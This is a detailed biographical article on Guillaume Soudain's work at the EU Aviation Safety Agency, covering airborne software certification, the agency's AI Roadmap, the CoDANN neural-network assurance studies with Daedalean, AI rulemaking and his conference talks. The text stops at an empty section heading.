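# Guillaume Soudain's career at the European Union Aviation Safety Agency

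## What did Soudain do before he worked on AI?

Guillaume Soudain is an aviation software specialist who has managed the artificial intelligence programme of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) since 2022. He worked as an engineer in industry for five years, then spent twelve years at the agency working on conventional software and electronics aboard aircraft before taking charge of its plan for AI in 2018.

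EASA, based in Cologne, is the European Union's authority for civil aviation safety. It drafts safety rules and must certify that each new design for an aircraft, engine or piece of equipment meets them before the design can enter service. Other parts of EASA write rules for maintenance, flight operations, crew training and aerodromes, and check how the national aviation authorities apply them. Soudain started in the Certification Directorate, which deals with the aircraft themselves.

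The main source for Soudain's early career is a short speaker biography that EASA (2024) published in a brochure for its Annual Safety Conference in Budapest. From 2001 to 2006 he was a software engineer in the European rotorcraft industry (helicopters and similar aircraft), developing automatic flight control systems. EASA does not name the company he worked for. He joined the agency in 2006 as a Software and Airborne Electronic Hardware Expert, and in 2014 became Software Senior Expert, in charge of coordinating the software aspects of certification across the agency. The biography was written by an employer and is good evidence for his posts and their dates, but it does not list the aircraft he worked on, so details of his daily work have to come from what EASA published about the job.

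### What a software expert checks

Engineers can measure how fast a metal part wears out, but they have no trustworthy way to put a failure rate on a programming mistake. A software fault is a design mistake that is present in every copy from the first day and takes effect only when certain inputs arrive, and nobody can test all the inputs to a flight control computer. Aviation authorities therefore ask for development assurance, which is evidence that the company specified, built and tested the software in a controlled way. They ask for more evidence where a failure would do more harm.

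The standard for this is ED-12C, which the European body EUROCAE publishes and its American counterpart RTCA issues as DO-178C. EUROCAE's *Software considerations in airborne systems and equipment certification* (2012) is the third revision of a text in use since the 1980s, and Longhurst's *Explaining DO-178C* (2026) still calls it the primary standard for both EASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). When Soudain arrived in 2006, the version in force was ED-12B, from December 1992. The steps below are common to both versions.

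Work starts with a safety assessment of the aircraft, which determines what would happen if a given function failed. The severity of the effects sets the software level. Level A is for software whose failure could be catastrophic, B for hazardous failures, C for major ones and D for minor ones; Level E software has no effect on safety. *AMC 20-115D* (2017), EASA's guidance on airborne software, explains that the standard consists of objectives, activities that would satisfy them, and descriptions of the evidence. The company must meet every objective for its software's level.

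It then writes its plans, followed by a chain of documents. System requirements lead to high-level software requirements, which lead to a software architecture and low-level requirements, which lead to source code. Test cases come from the requirements. Each document must be traceable to the next, so that an inspector can trace any line of code to the requirement it serves, or any requirement to its code and test.

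A small invented example shows the chain at work. Suppose a helicopter autopilot has to switch itself off in two situations.

| Link in the chain | Content |
|---|---|
| System requirement | The autopilot shall disengage when the pilot presses the disconnect button, or when its two attitude sensors disagree by more than 5 degrees. |
| High-level software requirement | The software shall set the autopilot to "off" within 100 milliseconds of either event. |
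| Low-level requirement | If the button input is true, or the gap between the two readings exceeds 5.0, set "engaged" to false. |
| Source code | `if button or gap > 5.0 then engaged = false` |
| Test 1 | Button not pressed, gap 1 degree: autopilot stays engaged. |
| Test 2 | Button pressed, gap 1 degree: autopilot disengages. |
| Test 3 | Button not pressed, gap 6 degrees: autopilot disengages. |

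The 100 milliseconds would need a separate timing analysis. For the rest, the company has to show that its tests cover the requirements, and then measure how much of the code those tests exercised, which is called structural coverage. The coverage required gets stricter with the level. Test 2 alone executes the whole line, which is enough for Level C (statement coverage). Tests 1 and 2 together make the "if" come out both ways, as Level B requires (decision coverage). But both tests would still pass if the sensor comparison were deleted from the code. Level A therefore requires tests to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself (modified condition/decision coverage), and for the sensors only Test 3 does so. A careful team would have written Test 3 from the requirement anyway, but the measurement reveals the omission if a team did not. Code that no requirement-based test reaches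 also points to a missing test, a missing requirement, or code that nobody asked for.

Software can still be wrong even with full coverage. If one sensor breaks and sends a value that is not a number, a "greater than" comparison with that value comes out false in most programming languages. The gap therefore never "exceeds 5.0", and the autopilot stays on with a broken sensor. All three tests still pass. A robustness test, which feeds the software abnormal inputs, would expose the problem, but the fix has to start with the requirement, which doesn't cover invalid readings. The method depends on people having written down each link, which is one reason it doesn't work well for software that learns its behaviour from data.

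In a lecture at the Collège de France, Gérard Ladier described how Airbus applies the process and reported zero in-flight bugs detected on the A320 in more than 50 million flight hours. That figure is impressive, but it counts only detected bugs and can't separate the effect of the standard from that of good engineers and a conservative design. In *Understanding the Overarching Properties*, a NASA memorandum, Holloway (2019) similarly concedes that nobody has ever demonstrated that current methods in general are sufficient in the abstract, but says they have a long record of being sufficient in practice.

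### How closely EASA looks

The company has to demonstrate that it complies, and EASA chooses how much of the demonstration its experts inspect. They do not repeat any of the work. Copigneaux (2012) reduced the agency's choice to "what" and "how much" in *Level of involvement in product certification*, slides for an EASA workshop. For software, the agency explained its method in a certification memorandum, a non-binding paper on how it intends to handle a technical subject. The fullest public version is EASA's consultation draft, *Software Aspects of Certification* (2011), which dates from Soudain's fifth year at the agency.

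Under that draft, experts work mainly by sampling. They take some requirements and follow them down to the code and across to the test results, as one could with the autopilot above. They also examine the coverage figures for several pieces of code and read some quality assurance records. If an objective is not met, the expert records a finding, which by default the company must resolve before approval. Ideas for improving the process count as observations, and the company may defer the resulting recommendations.

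A Level A or B project would typically have four reviews:

- a planning review, once most of the plans and standards are complete;
- a development review, once at least 75% of the requirements, design and code data are ready;
- a verification review, at the same 75% mark for the test data;
- a final review, after the last software build and before the approval of the system.

The reviews start early because a bad decision in the plans is much easier to correct at the first review than at the last. The certification engineer would give the company at least six weeks' notice of a visit and bring at least one person who knew software engineering and one who knew the type of system under review.

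EASA varied how closely it reviewed projects, grading its involvement in each piece of equipment as none, low, medium or high. The grade depended on the software level, the size and complexity of the product, any new technology or unusual development method, the company's past success with the standard, and the experience of its compliance staff. An experienced manufacturer making a familiar product could have fewer reviews or none. The agency could revise the grade during the project, depending on the quality of the work it had seen. This is a sensible use of a small group of specialists, but it relies on the agency's approval of the company's design organisation, since the agency accepts much of the evidence without having its experts read it.

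Soudain's first job title also covered electronic hardware, for which EASA issued a parallel memorandum with the same kind of guidance on reviews and on its own involvement. Both software and hardware specialists had to work with colleagues responsible for whole systems. An avionics or powerplant panel led on its own equipment, while the software experts checked the software documents and recommended whether to accept them. Each certification programme also had a software coordinator, who distributed the work among the experts and settled general questions of software policy. Soudain's post from 2014 was a different role that covered the whole agency.

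By then outsiders could see less of the procedure. The draft second issue of the memorandum, *Software Aspects of Certification* (EASA, 2013), moved the agency's review process and its rules on involvement to an internal Certification Handbook, available on request. In July 2019 the agency addressed its involvement publicly again, in a memorandum on the criteria for its involvement in product certification generally (EASA, 2019).

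### The guidance of his senior-expert years

Soudain was promoted shortly after EASA recognised a new standard, ED-12C, in September 2013. The agency did so through a document called AMC 20-115C, more than a year and a half after the standard was published. An AMC, or acceptable means of compliance, describes one way to meet the rules. A company may propose another if it can show that the result is equally safe.

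The main software document of his time as senior expert is the successor, AMC 20-115D, which EASA adopted on 19 October 2017. It was mostly meant to reduce differences with the FAA. Both agencies relied on the same standard, but their guidance on it differed on some points, which added costs for manufacturers selling on both sides of the Atlantic. EASA's explanatory note, *Regular update of AMC-20* (2017), reports 124 comments from 24 organisations, including Boeing, Airbus Helicopters and several national authorities, none of them opposed.

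One disputed point was how to treat companies whose working methods followed the old ED-12B. EASA let them keep using those methods for new software if, among other conditions, the methods had no known deficiencies and the company had already used them for a certified product at a software level at least as high. The two authorities also aligned their rules on qualifying software tools, and EASA added guidance on dealing with foreseeable errors during design instead of waiting for the code review. That guidance would help in cases like the autopilot's invalid sensor reading.

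EASA published two related documents in the same period. *AMC 20-152A Development Assurance for Airborne Electronic Hardware (AEH)* (2020) covers electronic hardware. *AMC 20-193 Use of multi-core processors* (2022), which appeared in the year Soudain changed posts, covers chips on which several programs run at once and can delay one another.

No source credits Soudain with work on AMC 20-115D, though as the agency's software coordinator he may well have contributed. EASA wrote the text jointly with the FAA, without a formal rulemaking group, and its explanatory note names no individual drafters. The software memoranda don't name any either, giving only a section and the title of the department head who approved them. In 2013 that section was "Safety, Software & Airborne Electronic Hardware". This is close to Soudain's first job title, so he probably worked there, but it does not show that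 he wrote the memoranda.

There is no known public record of Soudain in a software working group or on a conference programme before 2018. Holloway's list of contributors to the Overarching Properties Working Group, which met from 2015 to 2019 to look for a more abstract alternative to standards like ED-12C, does not include him or anyone else from EASA. EUROCAE's page for the Forum for Aeronautical Software, a joint user group with RTCA, names only the two co-chairs, and he is neither. This gap is weak evidence about how active he was, because certification experts do most of their work in meetings with manufacturers, which leave no public record.

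Soudain kept the software post for some time after he started working on AI. He gave his position as "EASA Software Senior Expert / AI Project Manager" on the title slide of *EASA AI Roadmap 1.0* (2020).

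## How did he come to lead EASA's AI programme, and what does the job involve?

EASA set up an internal task force on artificial intelligence in October 2018, while Soudain was still coordinating the agency's software work. The task force had to write the AI Roadmap, the agency's plan for admitting AI into aviation. According to the biography in EASA's *Directory of Photos and Biographies* (2024), Soudain has led the roadmap since 2018, so he very probably headed the task force too, though the short history of the task force in EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) names no members.

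None of these documents explains why EASA chose a software specialist, but the hardest problem with AI lay in his field. A neural network trained to recognise runways has no line of code that an inspector could trace back to a requirement. Its behaviour comes from the training images, and if they include no runways in snow, the gap will not show up as a missing requirement. A trained network may also give the same answer every time for the same image, yet respond unexpectedly to an image unlike those it learned from. EASA lists both problems among the main challenges in the roadmap, and concludes that existing development assurance does not cover learning.

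For a while Soudain did both jobs, and his slides on the first roadmap give both titles. The title slide is dated 1 February 2020, but he almost certainly gave the talk a year later. The file name points to February 2021, and the slides describe a joint report with the company Daedalean as already available, when EASA only published it later in 2020. The event's name, MONDAIS, also fits 2021, because 1 February was a Monday that year and a Saturday in 2020.

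The AI work was at an early stage then. Soudain listed four trial applications for testing the agency's draft guidance: runway detection with Daedalean, trajectory prediction with the air traffic organisation Eurocontrol, EASA's own trial of fuel consumption estimates, and trainee performance monitoring, which had no partner yet. He gave his own e-mail address for questions, but by 2024 his slides listed a shared mailbox for AI.

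He became AI Programme Manager in 2022, and EASA's *Conference Agenda* (2023) lists him with that title, presenting version 2.0 of the roadmap in May 2023. The new title matched a change at EASA, which wrote in the roadmap that its AI activity had become a programme across all its domains, with many specialists taking part.

He appears to still hold the post. EASA (2025) gave his title as Programme Manager for Artificial Intelligence in a conference agenda for August 2025. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*, a news item about a consultation in June 2026, also calls him AI programme manager. He was scheduled to present the roadmap's status and the agency's rulemaking priorities on 30 June 2026 at a safety forum, Flight Safety Foundation's *Data and AI for Operational Safety*. The notice that EASA (2026) issued for its own AI conference that September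 does not show whether he still held the post, since it is signed only "The EASA AI Programme team".

### What the roadmap commits EASA to

Version 1.0 appeared in February 2020. It covered machine learning, meaning systems whose behaviour comes from training on data, and it sorted applications by how much they leave to people:

- Level 1 assists a person, for example by advising a crew on a better flight profile.
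- Level 2 is human-AI teaming. The system makes some decisions or takes some actions itself under human oversight, as a virtual co-controller might when two aircraft are on conflicting paths.
- Level 3 is advanced automation, with little or no human intervention at the time. A drone that has lost its control link and must land by itself would be an extreme case.

By September 2026 EASA was also using a Level 0, for systems that process information without interacting directly with a user or feeding into a decision. It described this level in a discussion paper it presented to the heads of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities (EASA, 2026).

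Version 2.0, from May 2023, also covered older kinds of AI: systems built from rules and facts that people have written down, statistical methods, and mixtures of these with machine learning. EASA said it added them because some companies, faced with aviation's safety standards, were returning to knowledge-based methods. That is understandable, because an engineer can read a written rule and trace it to its source. EASA was much more cautious about systems that keep learning in service. It called this incompatible with current certification processes, since the software would continue to change after an inspector had approved it.

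The roadmap names no authors, and the executive director at the time, Patrick Ky, signed the foreword. It sets the agency five objectives:

1. develop a human-centric framework for trustworthy AI;
2. make EASA a leading oversight authority for AI;
3. support European aviation's leadership in AI;
4. contribute to the European research agenda;
5. contribute to the EU's AI strategies.

The second objective depends on the agency's staff, who do not build AI and risk knowing less about it than the companies they supervise. EASA is addressing this through training and partnerships with those companies. Under an Innovation Partnership Contract, the agency and a company study a technology together before anyone applies for certification. EASA called partnership "the only possible way" to meet the challenges of supporting industry projects. It may well be right, but the obvious drawback is that the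 agency learns much of what it knows about AI from firms whose products it will later have to judge, and the third objective gives it a stake in the success of the European ones.

The timetable has three phases. Phase I, for exploration and first guidance, produced drafts for Level 1 in 2021 and Level 2 in 2023. Phase II consolidates the framework, and Phase III, "pushing barriers", adapts it to later developments in AI. In the November 2025 slides *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, Waller, the agency's representative in Southeast Asia, dated Phase II from 2024 to 2027 and divided it into three kinds of work. EASA would continue exploring by extending its guidance to more techniques and to advanced automation, turn the guidance into rules, and work out how far to trust AI-based tools. Such tools can affect safety even if they never go on board an aircraft. In its 2026 paper, EASA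 proposed that a tool should need no qualification if somebody fully and independently checks its output, but should need it if a safety-related activity relies on the output unchecked.

Some of the dates have slipped. EASA promised in its roadmap to release draft guidance on Level 3 for consultation in 2025, but published it on 3 June 2026. Industry expected the first approvals of Level 1 systems in 2025, but Soudain said, according to CAPA, that an AI-based traffic detection system might be certified early in 2026. These delays are minor in a plan that runs past 2050. EASA also treated the more distant dates, such as around 2035 for Level 2 systems in single-pilot airliners, as industry predictions rather than its own targets.

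Companies could apply for certification before the whole framework was finished. In April 2022 EASA published its first special condition on machine learning. A special condition sets requirements for a product with features that the existing rules do not cover. By the time of version 2.0, Level 1 applications for general aviation (roughly, private and other non-airline flying) were already going through certification on this basis.

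In *EASA Artificial Intelligence Roadmap*, a set of slides from the first half of 2024, Soudain placed full autonomy beyond Level 3, with a question mark. He described it as future work, to follow only if it proves acceptable under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

### Who does what in the programme

The same slides contain the fullest public description of the programme. A steering committee is at the top, with Soudain below it as programme manager. Five projects are under him, each with a project manager and a technical lead.

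| Project | Project manager | Technical lead |
|---|---|---|
| AI assurance, safety and cybersecurity | François Triboulet | Xavier Henriquel |
| Human factors and explainability | Renee Pelchen-Medwed | Mathilde Labatut |
| Ethics-based assessment | Ines Berlenga | Axel Werner |
| Domain-specific consolidation and use cases | Giovanni Cima | François Triboulet |
| Internal impact of AI and demonstrators | Leopold Viroles | Ivan De Lepinay |

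The AI assurance project examines what evidence could replace the chain from requirement to code, the question closest to Soudain's old job. Triboulet, who has been on secondment from Eurocontrol since July 2020, runs the project. According to Flight Safety Foundation's *Francois Triboulet*, he previously managed software development for Eurocontrol's Network Manager, which handles air traffic flow across Europe. He also represents air traffic management in the programme, which may be why he appears twice in the chart.

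Pelchen-Medwed's project covers how people work with AI systems, including explainability, which is how much a pilot or controller needs to know about the reasons for an output, and how quickly. Berlenga's project assesses applications against the EU's ethical guidelines, on matters such as fairness and accountability. Cima's project applies the general guidance to the different parts of aviation, where a maintenance tool and a landing aid may need different rules.

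Viroles's project is about EASA's own use of AI. Soudain's slides mention automatic legal checks on draft rules and the use of data to decide where oversight is most needed. But the agency's digital transformation programme is in charge of introducing such tools, so even here Soudain's programme has only part of the responsibility. In a small earlier experiment, EASA staff used ChatGPT to write part of the chapter on EU strategy in version 2.0 of the roadmap, and had human readers correct it.

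EASA has not published a description of Soudain's duties, but its conference agendas give some idea of how the team divides the work. In August 2025 he had 20 minutes to cover the status of the roadmap, and then Triboulet, Pelchen-Medwed and Berlenga had an hour and a half for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. The split was similar a year earlier, when the agency presented the results of MLEAP, a research project on approving machine learning. In the agenda from EASA (2024), Soudain introduces the project with Henriquel and closes the event, while Henriquel and Triboulet give the agency's view of the findings.

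His job is therefore mainly to coordinate the projects. They depend on each other, since the guidance on assurance, human factors and ethics has to go into one Concept Paper (the agency's non-binding guidance on AI) and later into one set of rules. Somebody has to keep the parts consistent and on schedule, and answer for the whole programme to the steering committee and to outsiders. Not every technical choice in EASA's guidance is his, though.

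### Where the rules stand

The distinction matters most for rulemaking, which Cima leads. In July 2024 he presented the agency's rulemaking plan as manager of the project on use cases and domains. The August 2025 agenda lists him as Project Manager for RMT.0742, the rulemaking task on AI trustworthiness, which supplies the binding part of what Soudain's roadmap set out to achieve.

The need for it comes partly from the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and contains requirements for high-risk AI systems. In aviation, these requirements are meant to take effect through the sector's own rules, which EASA drafts. In version 2.0 of the roadmap, the agency planned to first write general requirements for all of aviation, and then work out what to add or change for each domain. In 2023 it expected the first step to produce a new "Part-AI", with separate requirements for authorities,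 organisations and the trustworthiness of the systems.

EASA published the first proposal, a notice of proposed amendment (NPA 2025-07), on 10 November 2025. An NPA is a draft that the agency publishes for comment before it decides. The agency now describes the contents as "detailed specifications" on AI trustworthiness, so the form has changed somewhat since the roadmap, but the two steps remain. The proposal covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems at Levels 1 and 2, but not Level 3.

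AIN reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) that the consultation would last three months, which would have ended it in February 2026. Comments closed in March, so EASA presumably extended the deadline.

The first proposal will have limited effect until the second one follows. It sets a general standard for trustworthy AI, but the rules for aircraft, air traffic control or aerodromes must still be changed to call for it. EASA planned to publish the second proposal in 2026, according to the agency's announcement as reposted in Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. It had not done so by 10 September 2026, when AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that the agency had yet to respond to comments on the first. The roadmap had set 2026 for the final guidance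 on Levels 1 and 2, which looks too early given that both proposals were unfinished in September.

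## What has he co-written, and what is his part in setting standards?

Soudain is listed as an author of two technical reports, both titled *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks* (CoDANN). EASA wrote them with Daedalean, a Zurich start-up that develops autonomous flight control software. No other technical report is known to name him as an author. The CoDANN reports set out learning assurance, which adapts development assurance to systems that learn from data, and EASA has based much of its later guidance on them.

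### The two studies with Daedalean

The CoDANN I project ran from July 2019 to March 2020 under an Innovation Partnership Contract and dealt with a camera system that finds the runway and guides an aircraft towards it. The 2021 survey *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* lists nine authors for the project's report in its references: Cluzeau, Henriquel, Rebender and Soudain from EASA, and five people from Daedalean.

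Soudain led the project at EASA, according to the joint press release reposted in Airscope's *EASA and Daedalean Created Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks* (2020). He called the work "a decisive step in defining a Learning Assurance framework". In the same release Luuk van Dijk, Daedalean's founder, thanked EASA's AI Task Force and spoke of "the group led by Guillaume Soudain", which is the most direct evidence that Soudain headed the task force.

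CoDANN II followed from July 2020 to May 2021 and used another Daedalean product as its example, a camera system that spots other aircraft. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) lists thirteen authors, including Soudain and five others from EASA. The principal authors are Henriquel and Daedalean's Corentin Perret-Gentil, so Soudain probably wrote less of it.

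EASA published only extracts of both reports. The full CoDANN I report has 135 pages and the public version has 104. The full CoDANN II report has 136 pages and the public version has 113, according to AVweb's *Daedalean and EASA Conclude Second Project* (2021).

### Why a neural network needs different evidence

Nobody can write conventional instructions for detecting runways, because there is no usable rule for which pixels make up a runway. Supervised learning uses examples instead. Cima and colleagues write f for the function that takes an image x and returns the correct answer f(x), here the runway's position. People mark the runway in many images, which produces pairs (x, f(x)), usually with small marking errors. Training adjusts the network's weights, often millions of numbers, until the network computes a function f̂ that is close to f on those pairs.

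An inspector cannot trace these weights to requirements. Structural coverage also becomes nearly meaningless, because the code that runs a network mostly multiplies and adds long lists of numbers, and a team could exercise almost all of it with a single photograph of a runway on a sunny day.

The important measure is generalisation, meaning how well f̂ matches f on images not used in training. A network may generalise poorly because it is too simple to capture what runways have in common (bias), or because it fits its training images so closely that a slightly different set would have produced a noticeably different network (variance).

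Testing can estimate a network's error rate only within limits. If a network makes no mistakes on n independent test images, its true error rate p could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence, because (1 − p)ⁿ falls to 0.05 when p is roughly 3/n. Showing a rate below one in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 images without a mistake. Showing one in a billion, the order of magnitude that aviation expects for catastrophic failures per flight hour, would take three billion. Successive video frames add little because they show nearly the same scene. Tests alone therefore can't show that a network is that reliable, and the CoDANN teams assessed the network as one part of a larger system with other safeguards.

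### The W-shaped process

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with requirements and design going down one side and testing coming up the other. The CoDANN teams turned this into a W because a neural network is verified twice, once after training and again after it is moved to the aircraft's computer. The steps below follow the description by Cima and colleagues, with invented details for the runway system.

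1. The team writes requirements, as it would for any aircraft system. The system might have to locate paved runways from 5 kilometres away, in daylight, with or without snow.
2. It collects images that match those conditions, marks the runway in each, and divides them into training, validation and test sets. Keeping some airports for the test set alone would show whether the network can find runways in general or has memorised a few.
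3. Before training, the team decides how to measure errors, which network designs to try, how to choose between them, and what hardware and software to train on.
4. It trains the candidates on the training set and compares them on the validation set, repeating this until it has a best model.
5. It runs that one model on the test set to estimate how well it generalises and to find out where it fails. If most errors come from long shadows across the runway, that goes into the safety assessment.
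6. It converts the model to run on the aircraft's computer, which usually differs from the one used for training. This may involve storing the weights with fewer digits to make the model smaller and faster.
7. It verifies the converted model on that computer. Execution time and memory matter as they do for any software, but the team also has to check the accuracy again, because rounding the weights could shift the detected runway by a few pixels.
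8. An independent check establishes whether the team used the data correctly throughout, and whether the data really represent the conditions in the requirements.
9. The team verifies the whole system against the requirements from step 1.

The test in step 5 loses its value if the team keeps repeating it. Someone who tries 50 models on the same test images and keeps the best one has partly selected for luck. Cima and colleagues concede that the wording of CoDANN I was somewhat misleading on this point, and specify that the test set must stay out of the repeated cycle in step 4.

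Even when a team follows every step, the results only support predictions about images like those in the test set. CoDANN II therefore covers ways to recognise unfamiliar images in flight, estimate the uncertainty of each output, and combine the network with conventional filters that track its outputs over time. Such a filter could reject a runway that seems to jump 200 metres between two frames. CoDANN II also surveys methods for explaining a network's outputs and discusses which gaps in learning assurance they might fill.

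Neural networks often run on graphics processors (GPUs), which perform thousands of calculations in parallel. The project team also analysed whether GPUs could comply with AMC 20-152A and AMC 20-193, EASA's documents on electronic hardware and multi-core processors, and described the challenges in an appendix. EASA left the appendix out of the first edition for confidentiality reasons and added it in January 2024, after Daedalean had made it public (EASA, 2024). The subject is close to Soudain's earlier work, but no source identifies who wrote the appendix.

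After the second study, EASA (2021) stated that the first, CoDANN I, had shown that it was feasible to use neural networks in safety-critical applications. That is a strong conclusion to draw from one landing system whose maker co-wrote the report. EASA was more careful when CoDANN I came out, and noted that the work relied on certain assumptions and a specific use case. The disclaimer in CoDANN II rules out any expectation of future certification and leaves the copyright entirely with Daedalean.

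Some support comes from outside the partnership. Cima and colleagues say their findings are compatible with those in a white paper by DEEL, a research project on dependable machine learning. AVweb (2022) reported that the American FAA also studied Daedalean's landing system, and that FAA staff were on board for test flights in Florida in March 2021. But that was another joint project with Daedalean.

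### The AI Concept Paper

EASA used findings from both studies in its AI Concept Paper. It opened a draft for comment in April 2021 and published the paper that December as *First usable guidance for Level 1 machine learning applications*. The W-shaped process is central to the guidance, but EASA had not yet found practical ways to meet some of the objectives, so it set up the MLEAP research project to look for them. According to EASA's *The research objectives and expected outcome*, the project was meant to streamline approvals in the short term. The researchers worked on generalisation, robustness, and whether data are complete and representative.

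Issue 2, published in March 2024, refined the Level 1 guidance and added guidance for Level 2. EASA kept Daedalean's landing system in it as a worked example. Soudain reported in his 2024 slides that the 2023 consultation had brought 900 comments from 34 stakeholders. Industry accounted for 49%, academia and research for 21%, authorities for 15%, air navigation service providers for 10%, airlines for 4% and airports for 1%. These must be shares of the comments, since 1% of 34 stakeholders would be less than one. Airlines and airports, which would have to work with many of these systems, therefore sent only about 45 comments between them.

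The June 2026 version, "Proposed Issue 03", is still a draft. EASA (2026) took comments on it until 12 August and described it as the last Concept Paper planned under the current roadmap. It adds Level 3 and two more kinds of AI: symbolic AI (the rule-based kind already in the roadmap) and reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and error from a score). Reinforcement learning does not fit easily into the W-shaped process because there may be no fixed set of marked examples to check.

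Soudain subdivided Levels 2 and 3 in his slides, as the table shows with invented landing examples.

| Level | Division of work | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1: assistance | The system informs or advises, and the person decides and acts. | The cockpit display highlights the runway. |
| 2A: cooperation | The system carries out tasks towards the person's goal, under that person's oversight. | The system flies the approach that the pilot has chosen. |
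| 2B: collaboration | Person and system work jointly and can adjust who does what. | The wind changes, the system proposes another runway, and the pilot agrees to take over the radio while it flies. |
| 3A: supervised automation | The system operates by itself, with a person supervising. | A drone lands while a remote supervisor watches several others. |
| 3B: unsupervised automation | Nobody supervises during the operation. | A delivery drone picks a landing spot with nobody watching. |

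For an AI system to count as trustworthy, EASA wants evidence of several kinds. In its September 2026 discussion paper, EASA grouped them under four themes:

- AI assurance, which includes learning assurance, control of the data and monitoring in service;
- transparency and explainability, so that users and authorities understand what the system is for and where its limits are;
- human oversight, including training, alerts and a workable way to override the system;
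- ethics and societal acceptance, which covers fairness, non-discrimination and public confidence.

The agency recommends considering these together rather than as separate checklists. That makes sense for the landing system, because a display of the network's uncertainty is useful only if the estimate is sound and the crew has learned when to distrust the marked runway. EASA also warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, since operators may trust a system too much or too little.

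No source credits Soudain as an author of any issue of the Concept Paper. EASA publishes it as an institution and names nobody in its announcement of Proposed Issue 03. But some of the paper's central ideas come from the two reports that carry his name.

### The industry standard

EASA's guidance gives companies objectives, but companies also need an agreed method for meeting them. A joint committee of EUROCAE and SAE International, an American standards body, has been working on one since 2019. The committee is called WG-114 at EUROCAE and G-34 at SAE, and its members come from industry, authorities and universities.

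The committee first checked whether existing standards for software, hardware and systems were compatible with machine learning. SAE International's *AIR6988 Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) contains the results and outlines what a new standard would need. A taxonomy of terms followed in December 2024. The main document, ED-324 (ARP6983 at SAE), is to cover the development and assurance of aeronautical systems that use machine learning.

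Soudain is a member of WG-114, according to EUROCAE's *AI in Aviation* (2024), the announcement of a video published that April. In the video, he and Rosemberg André da Silva of ANAC, Brazil's civil aviation authority, discuss how the standard relates to rulemaking. The announcement quotes neither of them, so it isn't evidence of Soudain's views. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the group's web page, lists Sandrine Serres of Airbus and Fateh Kaakai of Thales as chairs, and Soudain holds none of the other leadership posts.

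An industry standard has no legal force by itself. Companies could rely on ED-12C for certification because EASA had recognised it as an acceptable means of compliance, and ED-324 would presumably need similar recognition. Having regulators in the group makes it less likely that industry will spend years on a text the authorities then reject. It also means that EASA will judge a standard its own staff helped to write, though this is normal in aviation.

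Soudain's 2024 slides also list two committees on general AI standards among the agency's partners, the European CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 and the international ISO/IEC SC 42. No known record lists him as a member of either.

ED-324 is late. EUROCAE opened the draft for public comment from August to mid-September 2025 (*Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). That August, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish it in June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE still listed it as a draft, with a new target of 31 December. Two other unfinished documents from the group have the same target, so the date may be a placeholder. Three supporting reports are due in June 2027, including one on what ED-324 lacks for reinforcement learning, a technique that EASA's draft guidance already covers.

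## Where does he speak in public, and what does he say?

Soudain speaks mainly at aviation safety conferences, usually about EASA's progress on its AI Roadmap and what comes next. The table gives the evidence for each appearance, because a programme proves only that the organisers planned a talk.

| Date | Event | His part | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February 2021 (probable date) | MONDAIS | Talk on version 1.0 of the roadmap | His slides |
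| 16–17 May 2023 | EASA AI Days, Cologne | Presented version 2.0; helped introduce the MLEAP research project | Agenda, slides without speakers' names |
| 2–3 July 2024 | EASA AI Days, Cologne | Talk on the roadmap's second phase; MLEAP introduction; closing words | Agenda, EASA's summary, recordings |
| 2024 | ICAO Innovation Fair | Panel speaker | His slides |
| October 2024 | EASA Annual Safety Conference, Budapest | Speaker | Conference brochure |
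| 17 October 2024 | Conference in Toulouse | Talk on certifying Level 1 systems | Press report |
| 12 June 2025 | EASA–FAA conference, Cologne | Workshop speaker | Agenda |
| 27–28 August 2025 | EASA AI Days, Cologne | Status report, panel moderator, wrap-up | Agenda, EASA's press release on the event |
| 30 June 2026 | Safety Forum, Brussels | Talk on the roadmap and rulemaking | Programme |

He also appeared in the April 2024 video about the industry standard.

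### The AI Days and other conferences

Soudain had a prominent place in the first three AI Days, EASA's conference on AI in aviation. In 2023 he had half an hour to introduce the new roadmap, according to EASA's agenda.

His part in the 2024 edition is better documented. EASA (2024) published recordings of both days and a list of key points. The last point says that the "AI Programme Manager" emphasised collaboration based on feedback from the participants. The summary does not name him, but the agenda lists him as giving the conclusions. EASA had already accepted some feedback on its Concept Paper. The day's slides, which open with André's *The AI Act and its impact on the aviation sector*, include his colleagues' report on the 900 comments it received. EASA accepted 21% of them, partially accepted 22%, rejected 13% and noted the rest.

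In August 2025 almost 200 people came to Cologne and more followed online, according to an EASA press release (2025). Besides reporting on the roadmap, Soudain was due to moderate a panel on AI tools used within approved aviation organisations, such as airlines and maintenance companies. EASA confirmed in the press release that the panel took place but did not name the moderator. One panellist, Martin Ricklin, had just helped present the Lufthansa Group's study of a troubleshooting assistant based on a large language model. A mechanic who follows a wrong suggestion from such a tool could return a faulty aircraft to service.

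No source shows what part he had in the fourth AI Days, in September 2026. AVweb's report does not mention Soudain, though it covers an update from the rulemaking manager and a vote on ten AI systems that EASA had picked from 50 entries for its first "AI Olympics".

At the Innovation Fair of ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, Soudain shared a session with researchers and an Airbus engineer. Faggella, the head of a market research company, opened it with a talk called *AI Forces Impacting the Future of Aviation*. In one of his scenarios, safety and routing systems improve themselves in ways that people no longer fully understand. Soudain's slides were much more practical, covering the roadmap, the consultation, EASA's partners, the rulemaking plan and some environmental uses of AI, such as flight paths that reduce carbon emissions.

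EASA held the June 2025 conference jointly with the American FAA. In the agenda, EASA (2025) promised that regulators would share their views in the AI workshop, but Soudain was the only regulator among the four speakers listed. The others came from Collins Aerospace, the Lufthansa Group and NGFT Solutions.

### The problems in his 2024 slides

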